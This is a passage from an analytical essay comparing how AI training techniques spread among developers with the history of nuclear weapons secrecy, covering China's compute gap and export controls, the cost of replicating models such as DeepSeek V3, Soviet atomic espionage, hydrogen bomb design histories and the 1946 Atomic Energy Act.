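Outsiders also find it much harder to detect an AI experiment than a nuclear test. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a data centre that the Chinese company Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment and could tell that some of the fans were turning. Such images can show that a site is operating, but not what its chips are being used for. A leader may not learn that a rival has its technique until the rival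 releases a model.

### What it costs to copy a model

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of cheap replication. DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.6 million, based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It later reported that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost another $294,000. At those prices, hundreds of companies could afford to copy a leading model.

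The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time, as well as salaries and chip purchases. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. That figure overstates the cost of one model because the same servers ran many other jobs. Still, a newcomer would have to buy or rent far more computing power than the final run used.

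The figure may also leave out work that other companies paid for. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. The agencies said this allowed DeepSeek to understate its costs, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

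Experiments make up much of what the headline figure omits. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research rather than final training runs for the models it released. The same was true of the followers MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

Knowing a technique therefore saves an AI follower a larger share of the total cost than knowing the design saved a bomb-maker. Los Alamos and the separate research and development budget together took about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money. A follower that received all the results of this work for free would still have had to pay for the production plants. An AI follower that learns which technique works can skip many of the experiments that took up more than half of the leader's research compute, but not all of them, because it has to make the technique work with its own models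 and data.

### Whether followers have the same chips

An AI follower can move this quickly only if it has suitable chips. American and European followers can buy or rent them. Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, have more trouble getting them because the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines needed to make them, since October 2022.

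The early export controls still let Chinese companies buy powerful AI chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, made a version of its H100 called the H800 that complied with the first rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US government banned exports of the H800 to China in 2023, but later began to license some exports of a newer chip, the H200.

Chinese companies also get computing power from smuggled chips and from chips they rent abroad. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China in 2024. Outsiders know too little about the smuggling to narrow that range. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Investigators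 have looked into whether Megaspeed's chips reached China, and the company denies that they did.

In November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule to stop companies from getting round US controls by renting chips in third-country data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on a trade blacklist days later.

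American hardware and cloud services also help Chinese developers' models spread, as Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a customer elsewhere can run the model on Nvidia chips that the developer could not buy.

### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the gap differ because they compare different things.

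| Comparison | Ratio in favour of the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee against Huawei's Horinger site | About 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute that Nvidia and Huawei will each produce in 2026 | About 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye, discussed below |
| Total compute capacity of the United States and China | About 7 to 1 | Hoover Institution, discussed below |

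Cottier and Bye measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. They estimate that Horinger had about 81,000 in operation in November 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger is one of the largest in China, and only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed it. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

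Seven per cent of the leader's capacity is plenty for copying older work. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could in theory repeat in about 34 hours. In practice it would take longer, because chips lose time exchanging data and Huawei's need different software. A site of that size can test new techniques, but it is at a disadvantage when a developer wants to train a model as large as the leader's or run many big experiments at once.

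China is furthest behind in making chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip of the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which first shipped in 2022. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total production until 2030. The main obstacle is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon. The United States restricts sales to China of the machines that print the densest chips, and China probably won't have its own until after 2030.

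In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang puts America's overall advantage in compute at roughly seven to one. This is much smaller than its 25-to-one advantage in production, partly because Chinese companies use American chips as well as Huawei's. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power through large American cloud providers, the gap in available compute would peak at seven to one in 2027. If it instead stopped smuggling, remote rental and H200 sales, the gap that year would be 12 to one. Assuming the same American total in both cases, Chinese companies would have about 40 per cent less compute under the stricter policy.

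The overall gap can be expressed as a length of time. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If the American stock grew at that rate, it was a seventh of its present size, or about the size of China's now, roughly ln 7 / ln 3.3 = 1.6 years ago. That would put China about 20 months behind in compute. Yet Wang puts American developers only six to nine months ahead in model quality.

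Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of the shortage. They use more efficient techniques, learn from the leaders, and can concentrate their chips on a few important projects. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can usually gather enough to train one strong model, but it has more trouble supplying dozens of companies with chips for experiments while also serving millions of users.

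Money limits Chinese developers as well. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals, so the controls explain only part of the gap.

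### How far chips resemble fissile material

Chips are much easier to share out and reuse than fissile material. A developer with half the chips it wants can train a smaller model, or train the same model for twice as long, but a state with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb can't build one. A nuclear test uses up its plutonium, whereas a chip can run thousands of experiments before it wears out or becomes obsolete. Cloud companies also rent out AI chips by the hour, while no country would openly sell plutonium for a rival's bomb.

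Compute is still scarce at the frontier, where it is more like fissile material. A follower may understand a technique and still have to wait for enough chips to use it at full scale. The wait is less of a barrier than it was for the bomb, because the follower can release a weaker model in the meantime. But the compute needed to match a leading AI model keeps rising, so a follower has to keep adding chips to stay the same distance behind. The amount of plutonium needed for a first bomb, by contrast, did not grow as the United States built more bombs, and once the Soviet Union had a working reactor and separation plant, it had a lasting source of material.

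Chip factories resemble the bomb's production plants more closely than chips do. They are expensive, few countries can build advanced ones, and a country that starts late may stay behind for years even if it understands the principles. In one respect they may be harder to replace than uranium was. The Soviet Union responded to Allied purchases of uranium ore by searching for more, but China has to learn to build its own lithography machines.

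Trade has so far kept this years-long lag in chipmaking from causing an equally long lag in AI models. The Soviet Union could not buy plutonium, so it had to build the whole industry before it could finish a bomb. Chinese AI developers have bought, rented or smuggled much of their computing power from an industry that China has not managed to copy. Perfect export controls would make them rely on domestic chips, which could lengthen their wait for materials from months to years. Such controls would do much less to slow tests of new techniques on small models, because China already has more than enough chips for those.

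## Ideas and practical skill: what a secret can hold back

The long wait for plutonium makes it hard to tell how much time the Soviet Union saved by stealing the design of the American bomb. The project might have finished just as soon without the stolen design, because it would still have been short of plutonium. Historians' estimates range from almost nothing to about three years.

### What the spies supplied

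Klaus Fuchs was the most important of the spies. He was a German physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain, where the physicist Rudolf Peierls brought him into the British bomb project. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in 1944. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.

Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who was 19 when he approached the Soviets, supplied the design independently. David Greenglass, an army machinist, described some of the parts. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) adds Oscar Seborer, who passed on design information between 1944 and 1946. Having more than one source helped because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, suspected that the Americans were planting false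 information.

The spies also reported on how the United States made its fissile material. In *Spies* (2009), John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of enriching uranium and plans from a plant at Oak Ridge.

One of the most useful items was that plutonium would not work in the simplest type of bomb, which was why Los Alamos had abandoned its first plutonium design in 1944 and spent about a year on a replacement. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that this problem was completely new to the Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium of their own to measure. Fuchs's information let them rule out the simple design almost two years before they had a working reactor.

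### How much time the stolen information saved

Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) gives Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. That range runs from 16 to 40 months after the actual Soviet test in August 1949, which may be why some summaries of Holloway's book say spying saved one to two years and others say two to three. The Federation of American Scientists also cites estimates of about two years. These are informed guesses, since no one can test how long the project would have taken without spies.

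Holloway told the museum that the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If it had produced some earlier, its first bomb would have been the simpler uranium type. Without a working plutonium design, the Soviets would have had to wait for the uranium, and could have tested a bomb in 1951 or soon after. In that case the stolen design saved them about two years. Material was still the bottleneck, but the design determined which material they could use.

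But Soviet physicists would probably have solved the plutonium problem themselves. If they had discovered it in late 1947, after their first reactor had made a little plutonium, and had taken two years to solve it, twice as long as Los Alamos, they would have had a design by late 1949, only a few months after the real test. The weapon's design alone could therefore have saved them anything from a few months to two years. Information about production may have saved more time, because production took up most of the four years.

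American officials made a similar division. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that in September 1945 General Groves estimated the Soviet Union would need three years to develop the scientific knowledge and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems. Soviet physicists had been working on the science since the middle of the war, and Groves made no allowance for spies. Gordin concludes that the industrial obstacles slowed the Soviets most, as Groves had expected, but that Stalin could force the country to overcome them faster than any normal economy would.

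Gordin's earlier book, *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), questions whether the spies saved any time at all. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, so Khariton's team checked everything. Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most colleagues that the information existed. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he instead proposed promising lines of research at meetings and let the physicists do the work themselves. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, also thinks the time saved is hard to quantify, because the Soviets independently redid all the work.

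Kurchatov, who saw both the stolen papers and the research, thought they had let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". This is plausible even if the team checked every result, because checking one answer usually takes less time than searching for it. Suppose a team has *n* possible methods, only one of which works, and needs *t* months to test each. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it will take on average

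t(n + 1) / 2 months

to find the right one. If a spy identifies the right method, the team still spends *t* months checking it, so the tip saves t(n − 1)/2 months on average. With five methods and three months per test, the search takes nine months on average and up to 15, while checking the tip takes three. If there is only one plausible method, the tip saves nothing.

Gordin's doubts are most convincing for problems of that last kind, where Soviet physicists already knew what to try. Gordin also accepts that the stolen information removed a great deal of uncertainty. In the example, a search that might have taken three to 15 months takes three. That was valuable to a government that had to commit to reactors and plants before it could test a bomb.

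### Designing a bomb without secrets

By the 1960s, outsiders could design a plausible bomb from public information. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, showed this in the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to build a bomb. In 1964 the laboratory hired two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a weapon that would give a small country real military power. They had no access to classified information. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn.

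The physicists chose a plutonium bomb because they thought the simpler uranium type would be too easy. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced weapons designers worked out what would have happened. They had a design after about three person-years of work, spread over two and a half years. Livermore's specialists judged that it would probably have exploded with about the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

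The physicists had two large advantages over anyone starting in 1945. By the time they started, governments had published much more about nuclear physics and reactors, and the laboratory answered their questions about experiments, so they didn't have to build any equipment. No one built the bomb, so the experiment could not reveal manufacturing problems. Still, they finished the design in two and a half years, which is less time than any country has taken to build its first bomb. Even a tiny team could have finished such a design while other people were still producing the plutonium.

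### When the missing piece was an idea

Hydrogen bombs are better evidence of how much a secret idea can matter. Countries that already had fission bombs, fissile material and experienced designers still could not build a modern hydrogen bomb, mainly because they did not know how to use a fission bomb to compress a separate supply of fusion fuel, a method called radiation implosion. In the earlier formula for the capability lag, learning the method (K) took longer than getting the materials (M), so a longer search for the idea would have delayed the bomb.

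The United States had to find the idea too. During the war, the physicist Edward Teller had started work on a design that became known as the Classical Super. President Truman ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, although *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that nobody knew how to make one. The Classical Super did not seem to work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the successful approach in the spring of 1951.

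Fuchs had left Los Alamos by then. In 1948 he gave the Soviet Union an account of American work up to 1946, mostly about the Classical Super. In response, the Soviet leadership set up two groups of physicists. Holloway told the museum that the group under Yakov Zeldovich received the stolen material and the one under Igor Tamm did not. Andrei Sakharov, in Tamm's group, soon proposed a different design, the Sloika, named after a layered pastry. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, and it exploded with 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, but it could not be scaled up to the size of the American weapons.

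Soviet physicists meanwhile kept working on their version of the Classical Super, and according to Holloway gave it up only in early 1954. So the stolen information kept part of the Soviet programme on a design that didn't work, while physicists who had not seen it invented one that did. Comparing these two groups isn't a controlled experiment, and Sakharov was an exceptional physicist. But a leader's secrets can mislead a follower if the leader is wrong.

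American physicists had argued over this in 1952. Hans Bethe thought that anyone who followed Fuchs's information would fail as the Americans had. Teller replied that a competent team could have got from the old ideas to the new one. The Russian documents that Holloway describes mostly support Bethe, but they also show that Fuchs had worked on an early form of radiation implosion at Los Alamos and had passed the idea to Moscow. Soviet designers had it for years without seeing how important it was, and Teller and Ulam did not see it either until 1951.

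Wellerstein and Geist argue that the Sloika, a weaker but working bomb, helped the Soviets to recognise the solution. Their experience with it would explain how they arrived at the two-stage design only about a year after the 1953 test. Their first sketch of that design reused the Sloika as one of its parts. The two-stage bomb they tested in November 1955 used about a quarter of the nuclear explosive material needed for the large Sloika they had been planning, and they could make later versions far more powerful.

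Some people have suggested that the Soviet Union stole this idea as well. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) describes a book that credits an unnamed spy at Los Alamos, and reports that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. A letter that Soviet officials and scientists sent to their leaders in November 1955 makes the theory less likely. The writers did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, and thought so only because the American tests were so powerful.

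France's designers had the idea for months before they acted on it. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) is an insider's account, since Pierre Billaud worked on the French programme. French authorities did not support thermonuclear research until 1966. In April 1967 the physicist Michel Carayol proposed the essential idea, but his colleagues did not recognise it as the answer and kept studying others. That September a British official, reportedly William Cook, who had helped lead Britain's own hydrogen bomb programme, gave the French enough information to show that Carayol was right. France tested its bomb 11 months later, and Billaud believes the tip helped it succeed sooner.

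| Country | Work becomes a priority | Designers have the idea | First successful two-stage test | Time to find the idea | Time from idea to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | January 1950 | March 1951 | November 1952 | 13 months | 20 months |
| Soviet Union | February 1950 | Early 1954 | November 1955 | About 4 years | About 21 months |
| China | Late 1964 | Autumn 1965 | June 1967 | About 1 year | About 20 months |
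| France | 1966 | April 1967 | August 1968 | About 1 year | 16 months |

The table omits Britain, where it is less clear when the designers had the idea. The Soviet search looks longer than it was because many of the physicists spent those four years on the Sloika.

Each country tested a bomb less than two years after its designers had the idea, but the time the designers took to find that idea varied much more. A follower that learned the idea on the first day, and believed it, might have saved one to four years. In practice, the Soviet Union and France both had the idea before they knew how valuable it was. Confirmation from Britain saved France from testing the alternatives.

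These are the closest nuclear parallels to a secret AI training method. A follower with enough chips and engineers may be missing only one idea, and may even have considered and dropped it. The main difference is that ideas are quicker to check in AI. French designers needed long calculations and a nuclear test to confirm an idea, whereas an AI developer can try many ideas on small models in a few days. By the earlier formula, a tip saves less time when each test is short. If the AI developer has five methods to try and each takes three days, the tip saves six days on average instead of six months.

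### Skill that documents do not convey

Even a complete description of a technology may not be enough to build it, because the work may also require tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that making nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. The American weapons designers they interviewed described relying on judgement that new staff took years to acquire from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, even if it had the documents.

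MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence includes the growth of Los Alamos. Its founders had expected that a fairly small group of scientists could design the bomb, but by 1945 the laboratory employed more than 2,000 people. They also point to the slow progress of the countries that built the bomb later, none of which did so faster than the United States.

The second point is weak evidence about weapon design, because a lack of plutonium was holding up the Soviet bomb. It is better evidence about production, because Soviet engineers struggled with enrichment and their first production reactor despite the stolen information. They had to learn by running the equipment.

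An American case from the 2000s shows that even the original makers of a material may not know everything their process depends on. The United States wanted to refurbish some old warheads and needed more of a classified material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. Most of the staff had left and the records were incomplete. When a new plant followed the old process, the product had faults. Investigators found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern purification was removing it. No spy could have stolen that information in the 1980s, because nobody knew it.

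In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the nuclear policy specialist R. Scott Kemp gives the main counterexample to the idea that tacit knowledge is always a serious barrier. He studied programmes to build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Many early programmes succeeded with a dozen or two engineers, ordinary workshop tools and little or no previous experience, and they often had a working machine within about two years.

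Other countries had more help and did worse. Iran obtained centrifuge designs and parts from a Pakistani supply network in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Libya bought equipment from the same network and never enriched any. Poor management, foreign pressure and low priority may explain much of this, so the cases do not refute Kemp. But a single working centrifuge is much easier to build than a plant where thousands have to run together for months.

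The two arguments are compatible if tacit knowledge is a barrier mainly where practice is expensive. A small team can build a centrifuge, watch it fail and try again the following week, but it cannot do that with a plutonium reactor. AI engineers can similarly train small models over and over until they are good at it, so skill at that scale should spread quickly among developers. The largest training runs take months and occupy tens of thousands of chips, so few people get to practise on them.

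Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows some of what that practice involves. In 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or roughly one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Staff had to build systems that found faults and restarted the run quickly, and they kept the training going for more than 90 per cent of the period. A rival that knew the model's whole design would still need to learn how to do this on its own machines.

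### What makes an AI technique hard to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how easily a technique leaks. The first is its size and complexity. Some techniques fit into a few sentences of conversation, while a training pipeline, the system that prepares the data and trains the model, may take tens of thousands of lines of code. The others are the number of people who need access, the medium that holds the technique (such as code, documents or someone's memory), and whether outsiders can detect it from the product.

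These properties apply to nuclear secrets as well. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Knowledge | Size | People who need it | Where it is held | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea behind the two-stage hydrogen bomb | A few sentences | A small group of designers | Reports and memories | That a very powerful bomb exists |
| How to run a plutonium plant | Thousands of pages, plus practice | Thousands of workers, each knowing a part | Drawings, manuals and operators' skill | Very little |
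| The idea of a reasoning model | A few sentences | A research team, then much of the company | Code, documents and memories | That the model works through problems at length |
| A complete training pipeline | Tens of thousands of lines of code | Many engineers | Code, settings and engineers' skill | A few traces in the finished model |

Reasoning models were easy to notice. Users could see that OpenAI's o1 spent time on a problem before answering, and OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning. This gave rivals a short list of methods to try. At the other extreme, a small change to the training process might improve a model without leaving any sign a rival could recognise.

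A pipeline's size protects it less than one might expect. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines of code come to about two megabytes, less than many photographs. Nobody could repeat them in a conversation, but an employee with access could copy them in a moment. An engineer could also describe the most important of the pipeline's many small decisions to a friend over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the same training recipe may exist at once in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, so protecting one form leaves the others exposed.

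The study treats a technique's shelf life separately because it affects how much the technique is worth rather than how easily it leaks. Shelf life depends on how soon a better technique replaces it and how soon someone else discovers it independently. A secret therefore stops being useful when it leaks or when its shelf life ends, whichever comes first. Suppose a technique would leak after ten months, a rival would discover it after six, and a better one would replace it after four. The secret would be useful for four months, even if better security doubled the time to a leak.

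Nuclear ideas stayed useful for a long time. The American bomb design of 1945 was still worth copying in 1949, and the hydrogen bomb idea of 1951 is the basis of modern thermonuclear weapons. Some AI ideas also last, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from people's judgements of a model's answers. A rival that had stolen this method before publication could have used it on every model it trained afterwards. A particular pipeline probably becomes outdated faster, because developers keep rewriting it for new chips and larger models.

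### Which kind of knowledge gives leaders their edge

Compact ideas produced most of the measured progress in the past. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied why language models needed much less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. They tested many of the improvements developers had made and found that most gave modest gains. The largest share of the progress came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. Google researchers had described the transformer in a single paper in 2017.

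Every serious competitor uses the transformer, so it cannot be the reason one developer leads now. The lead must come from other advantages, such as more compute, better data, unpublished ideas or greater skill in putting everything together.

Meta's experience suggests that building a leading model depends in large part on skill. Its Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model in 2024, and few companies had more chips. Yet its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many users and did worse on several tests than models from DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips. Meta did not lack chips, and the main ideas behind DeepSeek's models were already public by then, though Meta may have made poor decisions or run short of time.

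The case for secret ideas is harder to test because outsiders do not know about the ones that have stayed secret. Followers have remained a few months behind for several years. This could be because leaders keep finding compact ideas that leak within months, or because they keep improving large pipelines that rivals can only match slowly. Both factors contributed to the lag behind the reasoning models of 2024. Alibaba had a model based on the same idea as o1 after 77 days, but no open model performed as well until day 130. By that rough measure, learning the idea took about 60 per cent of the lag and making it work well took the rest.

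Secrecy could hold back an idea for longer if the product did not reveal it. French designers knew for years that other countries had hydrogen bombs, but that did not tell them which of their own ideas was right. An AI developer that found an equally well-hidden method might keep it secret for longer than OpenAI kept the one behind o1, provided that its staff did not take it to a competitor.

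## Control of people: state programmes and a private labour market

An American bomb designer who left Los Alamos in 1946 had no rival company to join. The government was the country's only legal buyer of nuclear weapons and only legal owner of plutonium, and people could design bombs for a living only on its behalf. An AI researcher who leaves OpenAI can join Anthropic, Google or Meta within weeks.

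### How the American nuclear regime worked

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the bomb programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissile material in the United States and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. The Act also made it illegal to take part, even indirectly, in producing fissile material abroad. An engineer who had learned to run the reactors at Hanford therefore could not legally help another country make plutonium, even without revealing any secrets.

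The Act created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. A Senate committee added this provision in April 1946, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data. An earlier draft had left basic science free and restricted only technical information, but Quist reports in *Security Classification of Information* that Congress found the two hard to separate. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 also strengthened the case for tight control.

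Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born classified", even if the person who produces it has never worked for the government. As Quist explains, a private citizen without a security clearance could in principle work out something about nuclear weapons and then have no right to keep the notes.

The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who was to see Restricted Data. A person who disclosed it in order to help another country faced up to 20 years in prison. If the person also meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Even without such intent, the person could get ten years for disclosing it with reason to believe it would harm the United States or benefit another country.

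Managers inside the programme relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for their task. Quist traces this practice to the civilian scientists who ran the government's weapons research from 1940, although people often blame General Groves and the Army for it. The scientists wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Groves then enforced the practice more strictly. According to Quist, Los Alamos and the project's Chicago laboratory needed elaborate rules for exchanging information. The policy was looser within Los Alamos because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed their work.

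### What a weapons scientist could take away

A scientist who left the programme could teach, do unclassified research or work in industry, but could not discuss weapon designs with anyone who lacked clearance. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, went back to Cornell University after the war. In 1950 he wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission asked the magazine to remove several sentences. The magazine removed them and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

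Former employees could not make money from weapon ideas either. The Act abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and inventors had to report any such invention to the Commission within 60 days. In the 1960s, four companies that were privately studying gas centrifuges stopped when the Commission asked them to.

The government seldom needed the courts, and Quist knows of only one case in which it sued a private party for refusing to comply. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article explaining the hydrogen bomb, and a judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case after others published much the same information.

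American law could not control foreigners who had gone home. The British scientists from Los Alamos used their knowledge in Britain's own programme. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom it had captured in 1945 and put to work on centrifuges. It released him in 1956 without any papers, but he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia, and many later Western centrifuges developed from that design. By contrast, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan relied on stolen centrifuge documents, which he copied while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took to Pakistan.

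### How long officials expected secrets to last

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the American defence department, concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years. It thought one year was more realistic, because others would discover the information independently, steal it or learn it some other way. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the group, and Edward Teller was a member.

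The report is not entirely consistent. Elsewhere, the task force guesses that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and says that no one should rely on vital information staying secret for more than one year. Both figures are based on the judgement of experienced people rather than a count of actual leaks.

The Soviet Union received a description of the plutonium bomb before the United States had tested it. The idea behind the two-stage hydrogen bomb took longer to spread, as the dates below show.

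| Follower | Years after the Americans had the idea | Time the follower had spent on a priority search |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 3 | About 4 years |
| China | About 14½ | About 1 year |
| France | About 16 | About 1 year |

China and France took so long mainly because they started late. Each found the idea about a year after it began seriously looking. The task force's estimate therefore fits the record fairly well for a capable follower that is actively searching, but it is a poor prediction of how many years will pass before anyone else knows. The Soviet case also suggests that a good secret can be kept from a determined rival for several years, although many Soviet physicists spent that time on another design.

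The task force argued that secrecy had not delayed the British or Chinese hydrogen bombs for long. For China, this is true only if the delay is measured from when the country started work.

Others thought secrets could last much longer. *Security Classification of Information* quotes Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War. He pointed out that the United States had kept its work on detecting submarines secret for years. The book also notes that some Restricted Data had been classified for over 40 years. But a document can remain classified long after rivals know what is in it. The American government was still defending the secret of the hydrogen bomb in court in 1979, 24 years after the Soviet Union had tested one.

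The task force suggested that the government could declassify as much as 90 per cent of its secret scientific and technical information. It wanted to protect mainly detailed drawings and manufacturing methods, which it thought more worth hiding than research results. The Soviet experience supports this, because Soviet engineers struggled most with production.

### What secrecy cost the United States

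Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to work on a chain reaction, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had badly delayed the American bomb. He said American scientists should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon, but did not because the people who knew the relevant facts could not talk to each other. British scientists, who had no such restriction, reached the conclusion themselves and told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944, at least a year earlier than it did.

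This argument is only partly convincing. The Americans lost less than a year in reaching the conclusion, and avoiding that delay would have produced a bomb equally sooner only if all the later work had moved just as quickly. In the autumn of 1940 the United States was not at war, and its government might not have paid for enormous plants based only on a calculation. The physicists also did not need secret data to see that a bomb was possible. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had made the key estimate in Britain in March 1940, using theory and published results.

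Szilard had better evidence for a smaller delay. The US Navy had developed liquid thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt it until 1944. Szilard testified that at least two scientists had broken the rules to bring the method to Oppenheimer's attention. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Compartmentalization cannot explain the whole delay, though, because Groves had known about the Navy's pilot plant since December 1942.

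Groves defended the policy at a hearing in 1954, saying that if he had told the leading scientists about the whole project, they would have found too many other things to interest them and neglected their own jobs. In 1946 he had conceded that security sometimes kept a scientist from doing his best work. According to Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. If construction of the plants determined how long the project took, slower research in one laboratory would often not have delayed it.

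Compartmentalization also did less harm to the Manhattan Project than it would have done to most organisations. Quist points out that the project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists in the Allied countries, so the people best able to use a new result were often already inside. This advantage had gone by 1970, when the Defense Science Board reported that laboratories doing highly classified work were having more and more trouble recruiting the most capable scientists. One member of the task force predicted that American weapons research would become little better than mediocre within a decade if the trend continued.

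The most systematic evidence on the harm done by secrecy comes from patents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. An order stopped the inventor from disclosing the invention and suspended the patent application. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all of them at once in November 1945, so Gross could follow what happened to companies and technologies that had spent part of the war under secrecy.

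Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government records. Companies that had received many orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, and some temporarily stopped patenting. Companies that had no part in the government's war research suffered most. Their patents that had stayed secret for a long time also received fewer citations from later patents, apparently because other inventors had missed the chance to build on them. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), drawing on an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, which could have been secret for five years.

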